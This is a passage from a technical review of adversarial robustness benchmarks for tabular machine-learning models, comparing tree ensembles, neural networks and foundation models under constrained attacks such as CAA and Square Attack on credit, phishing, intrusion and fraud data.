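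Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that their attacks ignore domain constraints, including those that link packet counts to byte counts in network traffic. The scores are therefore hard to interpret as estimates of real risk. The attacks understate a model's robustness by including impossible records and overstate it by searching only briefly, and nobody knows which error is larger. Attacks that respect domain constraints remove the error caused by impossible records.

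### Attacks made on one model and tried on another

A transfer attack avoids the problem of flat scores by altering records until they fool a different model, called a surrogate, and then trying them on the tree ensemble. An attacker without access to the target might do something similar. The method also lets researchers test dozens of models on the same altered records.

*Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (Alatawi, 2026) used this method on network intrusion detectors. Alatawi altered malicious records with eight attacks, including FGSM, PGD, ZOO and HopSkipJump, to fool one neural network, then tested the altered records on that network and 14 other models. The published detection rates combine 205,224 altered malicious records with 230,879 unaltered ones. Separating the two gives the approximate rates in the last column.

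| Model | Unaltered attacks caught | Altered attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network used as surrogate | 92% | 18% |
| Second neural network | 91% | 68% |
| LightGBM | 98% | 75% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 94% | 56% |
| XGBoost | 97% | 48% |
| Random forest | 97% | 29% |

The surrogate does worst because the attacks targeted it directly. The second network caught more altered records than every tree ensemble in the table except LightGBM. The tree ensembles differ by as much as 46 percentage points, so a study's choice of ensemble could determine whether trees or networks appear more robust.

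If a record altered to fool the surrogate doesn't fool the target, that is weak evidence that the target is robust, because the alteration may not have crossed the target's thresholds. LightGBM's 75% may only reflect that it makes different mistakes from the surrogate, and an attack aimed at LightGBM itself could be far more effective.

Success rates also depended on the attack. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool, a method that looks for the nearest decision boundary, had median success rates between 82% and 88%. HopSkipJump averaged 53%, and ZOO did worse. In this study, ZOO and HopSkipJump queried the network, not the trees, so their scores can't be compared with those of Rajhans and Khawarey. The two papers' summary scores can't be compared either, although both are called the "Robustness Index". Alatawi's index is the mean of balanced accuracy and F1, two measures of classification quality, and one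 minus the attack success rate.

Alatawi also trained an ensemble of LightGBM models to label records as normal, malicious or adversarial. The average attack success rate fell from 56% for the undefended models to 3%. But the test records came from the same eight attacks on the same surrogate as the training records, and a second model could identify which attack had altered a record 97% of the time. The defence may therefore have learned to recognise traces of these attacks. For example, a fractional packet count would show that a record had been altered. An attacker who targeted the defended ensemble, or simply rounded the values, might leave no such trace.

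### What to measure for each family

For a tree ensemble, the most useful figure is the exact robust error, or a proven upper bound on it when the exact search takes too long. An attack that uses the trees' structure, such as Zhang and colleagues' attack, can supply the lower bound. When the evaluator can only query the model, Square Attack and HopSkipJump are reasonable substitutes, provided the report gives the number of queries and shows that adding more no longer lowers the accuracy. A ZOO score shouldn't be the main result, because a high score may show only that the probes were too short.

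For a neural network, PGD needs several random starting points and steps long enough to reach the limit of every perturbation budget. Square Attack is a useful second test because it can find adversarial examples that PGD misses when the network's gradients are misleading. A certificate can give the upper bound on robust error.

For both families, accuracy at each budget is more informative than a single average. An altered record should count as a successful attack only if it is still a possible record after rounding and recalculating any dependent columns. Transfer results belong in a separate column that names the surrogate, because the attacker in that setting has never queried the target.

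## Which robustness benchmarks for tabular data exist, and what do they cover?

TabularBench (2024) and TabAttackBench (2025) test how well attacks work on models for tabular data. Only TabularBench checks that altered records are still possible, and neither paper reports how well a tree ensemble resists attack. Some results for trees come from a study of tabular foundation models that used three of TabularBench's datasets and also attacked a random forest and XGBoost.

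### The attack behind TabularBench

TabularBench uses the Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA). *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes the current version, a successor to the 2023 attack on Lending Club loans. CAA first tries CAPGD, a fast gradient method. It then runs MOEVA, a slower evolutionary search, on the records that CAPGD couldn't turn into valid adversarial examples.

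CAPGD stands for constrained adaptive projected gradient descent. It tries to increase

L′(x) = loss(x) − Σ penalty(x, ω)

where the sum adds up the penalties for breaking the domain constraints ω. The attack works as follows:

1. Start from the original record. In a second run, start from a random point within the budget.
2. Take a step in the direction that raises L′. If the record is now outside the budget, move it back to the edge.
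3. Combine this move with the previous one, giving the new move three times the weight.
4. Repair the record by recalculating any column that a rule sets equal to a formula.
5. At set checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised L′, or if the best value has stalled since the last checkpoint.

The first step size is twice the budget, and the attack takes ten steps by default. A repair can push a record outside the budget again, so CAA checks every finished record and counts the attack as successful only if the record satisfies all the rules, lies within the budget and causes the model to misclassify it.

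On the Lending Club data, the repair step and the changing step size both made the CAPGD attack stronger. The network TabTransformer kept 27% accuracy under the full attack, 38% without the repair step, and 44% with a fixed step size. The repair step made almost no difference on the phishing data, probably because many of that dataset's rules are inequalities, such as a hostname being no longer than the whole address. Inequalities give the repair step nothing to recalculate.

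MOEVA, the multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack, needs only the model's scores, so it also works on trees. It keeps a population of 200 altered copies of a record and produces 100 new ones in each generation by combining and mutating existing copies. It rates each copy on the model's score for the correct class, the distance from the original and the total penalty for broken rules. Because it keeps these three measures separate, a copy that nearly fools the model but breaks a rule can survive alongside a valid copy that is further from fooling it, and their offspring may combine the strengths of both. Over 100 generations, MOEVA tries about 10,000 copies of each record.

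The two methods complement each other. Across 20 combinations of dataset and network, CAPGD succeeded on 477 records where MOEVA failed, and MOEVA succeeded on 953 where CAPGD failed. Running CAPGD before MOEVA, as CAA does, also saves time. Against one network on the Lending Club data, CAA took 10 seconds, while MOEVA by itself took 50.

### Five datasets and five networks

Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) found only five datasets that met the four conditions for inclusion in *Tabular Bench*. Each dataset had to be public with clearly defined features, come from a real application, have two meaningful classes, and have known relationships between its columns.

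| Dataset | Attacker's goal | Rows | Features | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD (Lending Club) | Get a bad loan approved | 1,220,092 | 28 | 9 |
| URL | Make a phishing address look safe | 11,430 | 63 | 14 |
| CTU | Hide botnet traffic | 198,128 | 756 | 360 |
| Malware | Make malware look harmless | 17,584 | 24,222 | 7 |
| WiDS | Make a dying intensive-care patient look likely to survive | 91,713 | 186 | 31 |

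According to the paper's appendix, LCLD has ten rules and WiDS has 30. The conditions don't require a plausible attacker, and it is hard to think of one for the intensive-care data.

The benchmark covers five neural networks designed for tables: TabTransformer, TabNet, RLN, STG and VIME. Each has an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. The benchmark also includes versions trained with extra synthetic rows generated by six methods. This gives up to 70 models per dataset, and the paper reports results for more than 200 in total.

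The table gives the clean and robust accuracy of the models trained without synthetic rows. The budget is 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm.

| Network | Credit, ordinary | Credit, adversarial | Phishing, ordinary | Phishing, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5% / 7.9% | 73.9% / 70.3% | 93.6% / 8.9% | 93.9% / 56.7% |
| RLN | 68.3% / 0.0% | 69.5% / 63.0% | 94.4% / 10.8% | 95.2% / 56.2% |
| VIME | 67.0% / 2.4% | 65.5% / 10.4% | 92.5% / 49.5% | 93.4% / 69.8% |
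| STG | 66.4% / 53.6% | 15.6% / 12.1% | 93.3% / 58.0% | 94.3% / 90.0% |
| TabNet | 67.4% / 0.4% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 93.4% / 11.0% | 99.5% / 91.8% |

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to which network to trust. On the credit data, the five ordinary networks have accuracies within about three percentage points of each other before an attack, but their robust accuracy ranges from zero to 54%. STG is by far the most robust, despite having the lowest clean accuracy.

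Leaving out the domain constraints can reverse the ranking of models. On the phishing data, RLN scored 90% against an attack without the constraints, the highest of the ordinary networks, while STG scored 60%. With the constraints included, RLN fell to 11% and STG to 58%.

### High scores from flagging everyone

TabularBench measures accuracy only on the class that the attacker wants to escape, such as loans that should be refused. A model can therefore score higher by refusing more applicants, including good ones. For example, one adversarially trained TabNet scored 100% on the credit data with or without an attack because it refused every applicant. The TabNet in the table scored zero because it approved everyone. Simonetto and colleagues leave collapsed models out of their charts, but less extreme cases remain.

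The adversarially trained TabNet has the highest robust accuracy on phishing, 91.8%. However, its accuracy on both classes together, reported in the paper's appendix, implies that it flags 59% of legitimate addresses, up from about 5% before adversarial training. STG is a better choice because it has almost the same robust accuracy and flags 22% of legitimate addresses.

The same check helps separate real gains in robustness from stricter decisions. The ordinary TabTransformer refuses about 38% of the borrowers who would repay. Adversarial training raises its robust accuracy from 8% to 70%, while the share of good borrowers it refuses rises only to 45%, so most of the gain is real. Adding synthetic rows from a generator called CTGAN raises robust accuracy to 79%, but the model then refuses 54% of good borrowers and gets slightly worse at ranking bad loans above good ones. This second gain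 may come mostly from refusing more people.

The paper also finds that clean and robust accuracy become correlated after adversarial training. On the credit data, the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.76. Part of this rise could have the same cause, because a model that refuses more applicants scores higher on both measures.

No method of making synthetic rows worked best for every dataset and network. CutMix, the simplest, fills half the columns of one row with values from another row of the same class. Combined with adversarial training, it gave the best robust accuracy in 7 of 20 combinations of dataset and network, but it lowered the STG network's robust accuracy on the phishing dataset from 90% to 43%.

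### Models that may only look robust

On the malware data, every network kept at least 92% accuracy under attack, even without adversarial training. Simonetto and colleagues call these models completely robust and leave the dataset out of their later experiments on defences.

The attack may have been too limited. Some of the malware features record which software libraries a program imports. If these are coded as 0 and 1, adding one import changes a feature by 1, which is twice the budget. The benchmark would therefore exclude this change, even though an attacker could easily make it. The 24,222 features are also a large space to search with 10,000 copies per record.

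On the botnet data, RLN kept 94% accuracy and VIME kept 41% after the usual 100 generations of MOEVA's search. Simonetto and colleagues found that both fell to zero after 1,000 generations. TabTransformer and STG still held up, but this doesn't prove that they are robust.

The search also looks incomplete on the credit data, where STG's accuracy under attack was 38.5% at a budget of 1 and 48.9% at a budget of 5. The larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does, so true robust accuracy can't rise with the budget. The attack must have missed adversarial examples at the larger budget that it had found at the smaller one.

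The TabularBench paper includes XGBoost only in a comparison of clean performance. XGBoost ranked the two classes better than all five networks did on every dataset except the botnet data. XGBoost's robustness would have been the most useful result for many readers, and MOEVA could have tested it.

### TabAttackBench compares attacks

TabAttackBench (He et al.) is designed mainly to compare attacks. It tests five white-box attacks on 11 datasets, with random noise as a baseline. FGSM, PGD and BIM (PGD without a random start) keep the change to the input within a fixed limit. DeepFool and Carlini and Wagner's attack look for the smallest change that makes the model misclassify the input.

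The benchmark's four models are logistic regression, a standard neural network, TabTransformer and FT-Transformer. It includes no tree ensembles, and its five attacks wouldn't work on them because all five need gradients.

The benchmark also measures how noticeable the changes are, in four ways:

- **Proximity** is the distance between the original and altered records.
- **Sparsity** is the number of columns that changed.
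- **Deviation** is how unusual the altered record is given the normal relationships between columns. A large loan with a small instalment can be unusual even if both values are common.
- **Sensitivity** divides each change by the column's standard deviation and adds up the results. A change of €1,000 counts for more in a column where most values are close together.

These measures are useful when a person will inspect the record, but a record can score well on all four and still be impossible. The US census dataset has 105 columns after encoding, 99 of them from categorical features such as marital status, and the attack settings don't prevent FGSM from producing a record with 0.9 for married and 0.1 for divorced.

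On the census data and COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the three fixed-budget attacks succeeded more often than the other two. On electricity data, all five had high success rates. The two transformer networks generally withstood larger changes than the simpler models, which He and colleagues suggest may reflect some inherent robustness. TabularBench gives reason to doubt this, since TabTransformer's robust accuracy without adversarial training was below 10% on both credit and phishing. However, the two studies used different datasets and attacks, and CAA is much stronger than a single gradient method.

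The formula for the success rate, as He and colleagues write it, counts every record that the model gets wrong after the attack, including those it got wrong before. Logistic regression misclassifies 36% of the unaltered records in Higgs, a particle-physics dataset, so an attack that changed nothing would have a 36% success rate. The largest budget, 1, is the full range of every column, so it allows an attack to turn any record into any other.

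### Attacks on foundation models and trees

In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran CAA on two foundation models, TabPFN version 2 and TabICL. They altered only the rows to be classified, not the context (the labelled rows that the models compare them with). They used TabularBench's credit, phishing and intensive-care datasets because its other two have too many features for these models.

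They also attacked a random forest, XGBoost and the five networks from TabularBench. The table gives clean and robust accuracy on the attacked class for six of the nine models.

| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| STG | 66.0% / 52.6% | 93.3% / 56.9% | 77.6% / 63.6% |
| VIME | 67.1% / 2.8% | 92.5% / 47.1% | 72.3% / 50.3% |
| Random forest | 64.6% / 27.5% | 95.9% / 48.3% | 49.3% / 11.0% |
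| XGBoost | 67.9% / 10.3% | 97.4% / 16.3% | 80.4% / 35.7% |
| TabPFN version 2 | 59.7% / 9.0% | 97.1% / 25.2% | 70.7% / 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% / 10.2% | 96.7% / 20.2% | 75.5% / 30.5% |

STG is the most robust of the nine models on every dataset. The foundation models score close to XGBoost and do not beat it on the credit or intensive care datasets. Newer foundation models may behave differently.

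The comparison favours the trees because CAPGD, a gradient attack, can't attack them. CAA uses only MOEVA on a random forest or XGBoost, but uses both attacks on every network. This makes a large difference on the credit data, where the forest appears far more robust than VIME. In the paper that introduced CAA, VIME kept 24% accuracy under MOEVA alone, almost as much as the forest's 27.5%.

Transfer attacks confirm that the forest's robust accuracy figure is too high. When Djilani and colleagues tested the forest on credit records they had altered to fool VIME, its accuracy fell to 6.5%. These records satisfied the same rules and budget as those in the direct attack, so the forest's true robust accuracy on this data can be no higher than about 6.5%, and its apparent advantage over VIME mostly disappears.

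This didn't happen on the other two datasets, where direct attacks did more damage to both kinds of trees than any transferred attack. The best approach is to run both direct and transferred attacks and count a record as broken if either succeeds. Exact verification would determine whether any successful attack exists, but it wasn't run on any of the models. Many of the phishing and intensive-care rules are linear or if-then conditions, which a mixed-integer program can express if it includes variables for the column values.

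Foundation models can also serve as surrogates. Records altered to fool TabICL reduced XGBoost's accuracy on the intensive care data from 80% to 57%, more than records made with any other model except XGBoost itself. TabNet was a much better surrogate for the random forest, whose accuracy was 12% on records made with TabNet and 28% on records made with TabICL.

An attacker who uses a copy of TabPFN may not have the same context as the target. On the credit data, TabPFN's accuracy was 9% under attacks made with the exact context, 33% with a different sample of 10,000 loans, and 46% with a tenth of the real context. Keeping the context secret could therefore help a lender, but it would help a hospital less, because the corresponding figures for intensive care were 31%, 35% and 37%.

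### Defending a foundation model through its context

Besides ordinary adversarial training, which changes a model's weights, Djilani and colleagues tried changing the context. They split the labelled rows into five parts and attacked each part in turn, using the other four as context. They replaced the attacked rows with their altered versions, keeping the correct labels, before moving on to the next part. They made up to 20 passes, starting each attack from the original row so that the changes didn't build up.

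| Robust accuracy | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN, no defence | 9.0% | 25.2% | 30.8% |
| TabPFN, new weights | 12.0% | 31.2% | 31.1% |
| TabPFN, new context | 41.2% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| TabICL, no defence | 10.2% | 20.2% | 30.5% |
| TabICL, new weights | 20.4% | 22.6% | 32.2% |
| TabICL, new context | 39.6% | 75.6% | 54.7% |

These gains don't come from flagging everyone, since TabPFN's accuracy across both classes on the credit data fell only from 68.1% to 67.5% with the new context. The best adversarially trained networks are still more robust. TabTransformer reaches 70% on credit, and STG reaches 90% on phishing.

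The results depend heavily on building the context with a strong attack. With a context built using only CAPGD, TabPFN's accuracy on phishing was 95% under CAPGD but 26% under CAA, about the same as with no defence. Testing this model with CAPGD alone would have made the defence look effective.

### Altering the labelled examples

Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, mainly altered the labelled examples instead. These changes resemble an attacker's edits to a lender's past records, or errors in those records. The study, from Morgan Stanley, covers the foundation models TabPFN version 2, TabICL version 2 and Mitra. For comparison, they retrained XGBoost on the same altered data.

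The table gives the average change in accuracy on 24 datasets, in percentage points. Without any changes, TabPFN was 88.2% accurate, TabICL 88.8% and XGBoost 86.3%.

| Change | TabPFN | TabICL | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add noisy rows, half as many as the real ones | −1.5 | −0.6 | −1.6 |
| Flip the labels of rows that are closest to the others | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.8 |
| Flip labels near the decision boundary | −1.9 | −1.2 | −2.3 |
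| Apply a cube-root transformation to each column | −1.1 | −0.3 | 0.0 |
| Replace values with their ranks | −8.0 | −10.1 | −7.6 |

In the second test, which puts wrong labels on rows that resemble many others, XGBoost lost slightly more accuracy than TabPFN, though the margins of error overlap. The test targets a suspected weakness in TabPFN. Biloš and colleagues found that its predictions work much like a vote among similar labelled rows, so these wrong labels should be especially harmful.

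The rank test is harder to interpret. Trees split columns by the order of their values, so a transformation that preserves order shouldn't affect XGBoost if it is applied to every row in the same way. The cube-root test supports this. XGBoost's loss of 7.6 points with ranks suggests that the training and test rows were transformed differently. If the researchers ranked them separately, for example, the same income could be 400th in the training data and 100th in the smaller test set.

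These tests also don't measure robust accuracy in the sense used elsewhere, because they apply a fixed change to the data rather than searching for the worst change to each record, and they share no common limit on the size of the change. TabPFN and TabICL stayed at least as accurate as XGBoost on average, but a bank can learn little from this about applicants who tailor their forms to get approved.

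### Coverage

The table adds the 2025 experiments by Gerlach and colleagues on robust tree training, to show what the benchmarks leave out.

| Study | Data | Models attacked | Attacks | Rules between columns | Exact verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularBench | 5 datasets: credit, phishing, botnets, malware, intensive care | 5 kinds of neural network | CAA | Yes | No |
| TabAttackBench | 11 datasets, 8 of them purely numerical | Logistic regression, 3 neural networks | 5 gradient attacks | No | No |
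| Djilani and colleagues | 3 TabularBench datasets | 2 foundation models, 5 networks, random forest, XGBoost | CAPGD, CAA, transfer | Yes | No |
| Biloš and colleagues | 24 datasets in the comparison with XGBoost | 3 foundation models, XGBoost and other baselines | Fixed changes, mostly to labelled data | No | No |
| Gerlach and colleagues | 6 datasets, including credit, malware and card fraud | Random forests and boosted trees | Exact search | No | Yes |

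TabularBench comes closest to a standard robustness benchmark for tabular data. It has public data, written rules, downloadable trained models and a leaderboard open to new entries. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted the paper in 2024. But TabularBench isn't yet as established as RobustBench is for images. The Luxembourg Institute of Health's research portal lists four Scopus citations for the paper, and the foundation-model study that reused TabularBench's datasets shares three authors with it.

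Unlike in 2019, tabular datasets for comparing trees with neural networks now exist, but neither benchmark's published results include that comparison. Djilani and colleagues come closest by testing trees and networks on the same records under the same rules. Their random forest result on credit data shows why it would not be enough to add trees to TabularBench's leaderboard and test them only with CAA.

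## What must be held equal when trees and neural networks are compared?

Several conditions can determine which model family looks more robust. One is attack strength, which distorted the random forest's score in the tests by Djilani and colleagues. Another is how an evaluation handles the rules that valid records obey, which Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) studied in *FraudBench*. They used four financial datasets to test a neural network, XGBoost, and an ensemble that averages the fraud probabilities from those two models and a logistic regression.

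### One attack under four protocols

A protocol here is a procedure for running and scoring an attack. Zeng and colleagues kept the data, models and budget fixed and compared four protocols:

- **Unconstrained:** the attack ignores the rules, and every altered record counts.
- **Filtered:** the attack is the same, but altered records that break a rule don't count.
- **Constrained:** the attack repairs the record after each step, for example by recalculating the loan instalment from its formula or restoring a single valid category.
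- **Constrained and masked:** the attack also leaves alone any column that the attacker couldn't change, such as a credit bureau's records.

The table shows the results of attacking the undefended network with CAPGD, the gradient attack from TabularBench, at ε = 0.1. The loans come from Lending Club and the online payments from IEEE-CIS, a fraud dataset. A valid success is an altered record that obeys the rules and changes the prediction. PR-AUC measures how well a model ranks bad records above good ones. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of bad records, 0.20 for the loans and 0.035 for the payments.

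| Protocol | Loans: valid successes | Loans: PR-AUC | Payments: valid successes | Payments: PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 0.308 | – | 0.433 |
| Unconstrained | 3.7 | 0.105 | 0 | 0.075 |
| Filtered | 3.7 | 0.306 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Constrained | 2,071.0 | 0.105 | 93.7 | 0.079 |
| Constrained and masked | 2,832.3 | 0.105 | 4.3 | 0.412 |

The counts are averages over three runs, each with about 26,800 test loans or 11,800 test payments. A lender that only filtered out attacks that break the rules would find about four successful ones and conclude that its network was safe, even though an attacker who follows the rules from the start finds more than 700 times as many.

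On the loans, the mask raises the count of valid successes even though it gives the attacker fewer options. The attack changed about 2,830 predictions with or without the mask, but without it, roughly a quarter of those records broke a rule that the repair step doesn't cover. On the payments, the mask cut the valid successes from 93.7 to 4.3, probably because the network relies on columns that a fraudster can't change.

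All three unfiltered protocols have a PR-AUC of 0.105 on the loans, even though one produces 3.7 valid successes and another 2,832.3. That score is about as low as PR-AUC can go when 20% of borrowers default, so it can't measure any further damage.

The same problem appears with trees. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) attacked a CatBoost model that detects network intrusions. HopSkipJump changed 81.8% of the model's predictions when it ignored the rules, in one case by putting 247,739 in a column that should hold 0 or 1. Discounting for unrealistic records lowered that rate to 0.12%. A2PM, an attack that preserves the structure of tables, changed 89.2% of predictions, and the discount did not lower its rate. On the paper's 100-point scale, CatBoost's worst-case robustness was 73 with the unsuitable attacks and 13 with the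 suitable ones.

### Rankings that change with the protocol

CAPGD needs gradients, which tree ensembles lack, so Zeng and colleagues used Square Attack to compare model families. The table gives PR-AUC for undefended models. Sparkov is a set of simulated card payments.

| Dataset | Protocol | Network | XGBoost | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS payments | Unconstrained | **0.109** | 0.037 | 0.063 |
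| | Filtered | 0.432 | **0.548** | 0.516 |
| Lending Club loans | Unconstrained | 0.121 | **0.179** | 0.139 |
| | Filtered | 0.305 | 0.360 | **0.367** |
| Sparkov payments | Unconstrained | 0.003 | **0.109** | 0.074 |
| | Filtered | 0.625 | **0.678** | 0.507 |

On IEEE-CIS, the network drops from first to last after filtering, and XGBoost rises from last to first. On the loan data, the ensemble overtakes XGBoost. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the protocol can change which model a bank would choose.

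The filtered scores are weak evidence about robustness, though. The network's clean scores on the three datasets are 0.433, 0.308 and 0.626, and its filtered scores are within 0.003 of them. The paper describes filtering as removing invalid records. But under CAPGD none of the altered IEEE-CIS records was valid, and an empty set has no score, so the evaluation presumably replaced the invalid records with the originals. If so, filtering means testing the models on nearly clean data. The paper's tables give no clean scores for XGBoost, but the same thing probably happened there, in which case XGBoost leads after filtering because it scores higher on clean data.

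One ranking is therefore based mostly on impossible records, and the reversed ranking mostly on unaltered ones. A bank needs to know how the models compare when the attacker's changes obey the data's constraints, and neither ranking shows this. The benchmark lists no experiment with a constrained Square Attack, so XGBoost has no score for one. The mixed ensemble scored 0.030 under the constrained attack on IEEE-CIS with the mask, compared with 0.412 for the network. But the ensemble had scored 0.063 under the unconstrained Square Attack. A constrained attack shouldn't do more damage than an unconstrained one of equal strength, so the ensemble's two scores don't belong in the same ranking.

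A fourth dataset of real card payments has anonymised columns and no rules, so the protocol makes no difference, but attack strength still does. XGBoost scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which is no better than random ranking. Part of that gap may come from larger changes to the inputs, since HopSkipJump doesn't keep to a fixed budget by itself.

### Trees and networks under the same mask

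*Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) comes closer to the missing comparison. Zaro trained two tree ensembles and two neural networks to detect attacks in network traffic, using a corrected version of the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. For all four models, the attacker could change the same 42 of 82 features, mostly the size and timing of the packets sent. The table gives the share of malicious traffic each model still detected under the strongest attack tried.

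| Model | ε = 0.2 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 99.7% | 99.3% |
| XGBoost | 99.7% | 99.2% |
| FT-Transformer | 94.6% | 66.7% |
| Convolutional network | 90.9% | 18.7% |

An exact search confirmed the trees' results on a sample of the traffic. Zaro also checked the altered records against eight formulas that link the features, and found that attacks often violated the formulas. When he repeated the experiment with the formulas enforced, the two families ranked in the same order, so constraints don't always matter as much as they did on the loans.

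The trees' lead may depend on the mask, which stops the attacker from changing some features. Zaro suggests, but did not test, that many of the trees' splits use these features, such as the server's replies. He also used networks of only moderate size and training, and gave no model any defence.

Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models*, also attacked XGBoost on CIC-IDS2017 and found it easy to fool.

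| | Zaro | Nassiri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training rows | about 121,000 | 2,000 |
| Features the attacker can change | 42 of 82 | all 75 |
| Unit of ε | standard deviation of the logarithm | standard deviation of the raw value |
| XGBoost's result | proof that at least 99.3% of sampled malicious traffic stays detected at ε = 0.5 | attack changes at least 38.5% of correct predictions at ε = 0.3 |

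Nassiri and colleagues had also removed seven features, each of which could separate benign from malicious traffic almost by itself. Any of these differences could explain the gap. Someone could make either family look better by taking a tree result from one paper and a network result from the other.

### What ε means after scaling

Min–max scaling makes each column run from 0 to 1, so an attacker can change a value by up to ε times the column's range. Standard scaling divides by the standard deviation, so the attacker can change it by up to ε standard deviations. Amounts in the card data range from 0 to 25,691 with a standard deviation of 250, according to OpenML, an online dataset repository. At ε = 0.1, an attacker can change a payment by up to 2,569 under min–max scaling but only 25 under standard scaling.

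Choosing a smaller ε for min–max scaling doesn't fix this, because the ratio between the two scales differs from column to column. It is about 100 for these amounts and about 3.5 for a column whose values are spread evenly. Suppose payments are spread evenly over the day, and two models classify a €100 payment made at noon. Model A changes its answer if the amount rises above €200, and model B changes its answer if the time moves by half an hour.

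| Budget | Amount can change by | Time can change by | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 standard deviations | €25 | 42 minutes | robust | fooled |
| 0.01 of the range | €257 | 14 minutes | fooled | robust |

A tree gives the same predictions whether its features are raw or rescaled, but rescaling alters which changes an attacker may make to them. For a fair test, the limits on those changes should apply to the raw values and be the same for every model.

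A budget means something different on other scales. Zaro translates his budgets back into raw units, where an attacker can roughly double a typical feature at ε = 0.2 and multiply it by five at ε = 0.5. Castiglione and colleagues propose a budget in percentiles, so that at ε = 0.1 an applicant with a median income could claim an income anywhere from the 40th to the 60th percentile. A single extreme value in the data hardly affects such a budget, but the same shift in percentiles may still take the attacker more effort in some columns than in others.

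Even when perturbations are measured on the same scale, the choice of ε can change which model looks more robust. Nassiri and colleagues measured how many more predictions their attack changed than random noise of the same size did. On traffic from household devices, this excess for XGBoost peaked at 52 percentage points at ε = 0.1 and fell to 39 points at ε = 0.5. For the foundation model TabICL, it rose from 0.1 points at ε = 0.05 to 51 points at ε = 0.5, so TabICL looks safer at small budgets and XGBoost at the largest.

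He et al. use the most common value of ε for each attack, rather than raising ε for each model until the attack stops improving. They find that the point where improvement stops varies too much between models and datasets for a sound comparison. A more robust model would face a larger attack, so its greater robustness might not show in the results.

### Encoding categories

One-hot encoding gives every category its own yes/no column. At ε = 0.1, an attack can lower the 1 for the current category to 0.9 and raise another category's 0 to 0.1. The repair step in FraudBench then sets the largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0, which always restores the original category. Its constrained attacks therefore can't change any category at this budget, such as the card type in a fraud record or the term of a loan (36 or 60 months).

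Integer codes have the opposite problem. If a table has 100 equally common email providers coded 0 to 99, the codes have a standard deviation of about 29. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations then lets an attacker switch only to one of the four providers with the nearest codes.

Suppose an evaluator gives a network one-hot columns and a tree ensemble integer codes, as many practitioners would. An attacker can then change the provider in the tree ensemble's input but not in the network's. If both models rely on the provider, the network will look more robust even if a real switch would fool it just as easily. The attack should instead alter the original record, which is then encoded separately for each model. That way, the threat model determines which switches are allowed, regardless of how the data is encoded.

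### Equal tuning

Tuning can reverse a ranking without any change to the attack, as it did on MNIST when retuning moved an old certified training method ahead of SortNet.

Recent comparisons on tabular data differ in how much the models were tuned. Nassiri and colleagues left XGBoost at its default settings, apart from technical options. Djilani and colleagues attacked conventional models that had gone through 100 rounds of tuning. An evaluator can give each model family the same number of tuning trials or the same computing time. Equal time favours models that train quickly, often trees, so a report should give both the number of trials and the computing time.

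The goal of tuning also has to match. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, compared neural networks with models that predict from similarity to the training rows, and chose the settings with the best clean accuracy. That is reasonable for studying how robust models are by default. But if one family is tuned for clean accuracy and the other for robustness, the comparison measures the tuning as much as the models. Tuning for both clean accuracy and robustness made even ordinary forests competitive on half of Gerlach and colleagues' datasets.

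### Different clean accuracy

Models rarely perform equally well before an attack. *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared trees, neural networks and foundation models on 3,030 datasets and found no overall winner, so which model performs better depends on the dataset.

Robust accuracy, reported alongside clean accuracy, is a better basis for ranking models than the amount of accuracy lost under attack. On the intensive-care data, TabPFN lost 39.9 percentage points and XGBoost lost 44.7, yet XGBoost was more accurate both before and after the attack.

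If one model is better on clean data and the other under attack, the choice depends on how common attacks are. On the credit data, XGBoost refuses 67.9% of bad loans normally and 10.3% under attack. STG, the most robust undefended network, refuses 66.0% and 52.6%. If a share p of bad applicants attack, the two refuse equally many bad loans when

67.9 − 57.6p = 66.0 − 13.4p

which gives p ≈ 0.043. STG refuses more bad loans once about one bad applicant in 23 attacks. This assumes that both models refuse the same share of good borrowers, which an evaluator would have to check.

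### Defended and undefended models

On the same credit data, direct attack reduced the undefended RLN network to 0% accuracy and the undefended random forest to 27.5%, but adversarial training raised RLN's accuracy under attack to 63.0%. The forest was therefore more robust than the undefended network but less robust than the defended one. Neither comparison includes a forest trained to be robust, such as one built with GROOT, so neither shows which family is better when both are defended.

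A fair comparison includes an undefended and a defended model from each family, with both defences trained for the same threat model. Djilani and colleagues trained their defences at ε = 0.3 and attacked at ε = 0.5, while Zeng and colleagues used the same ε for both. Robust trees are usually trained as if every column could move by ε independently. If the network's adversarial training respects the fixed columns and the formulas between columns, the network is trained for the actual test and the trees for a different one. Keeping fixed columns fixed during tree training is easy, but formulas are harder to include, so a shared threat model is the most difficult condition to meet with current methods.

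### Metrics when fraud is rare

Only 0.17% of the payments in the card data are fraudulent. A model that approves every payment is therefore 99.83% accurate, and no attack by a fraudster can lower that figure. A model that catches 80% of fraud and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate payments is less accurate, at 98.97%.

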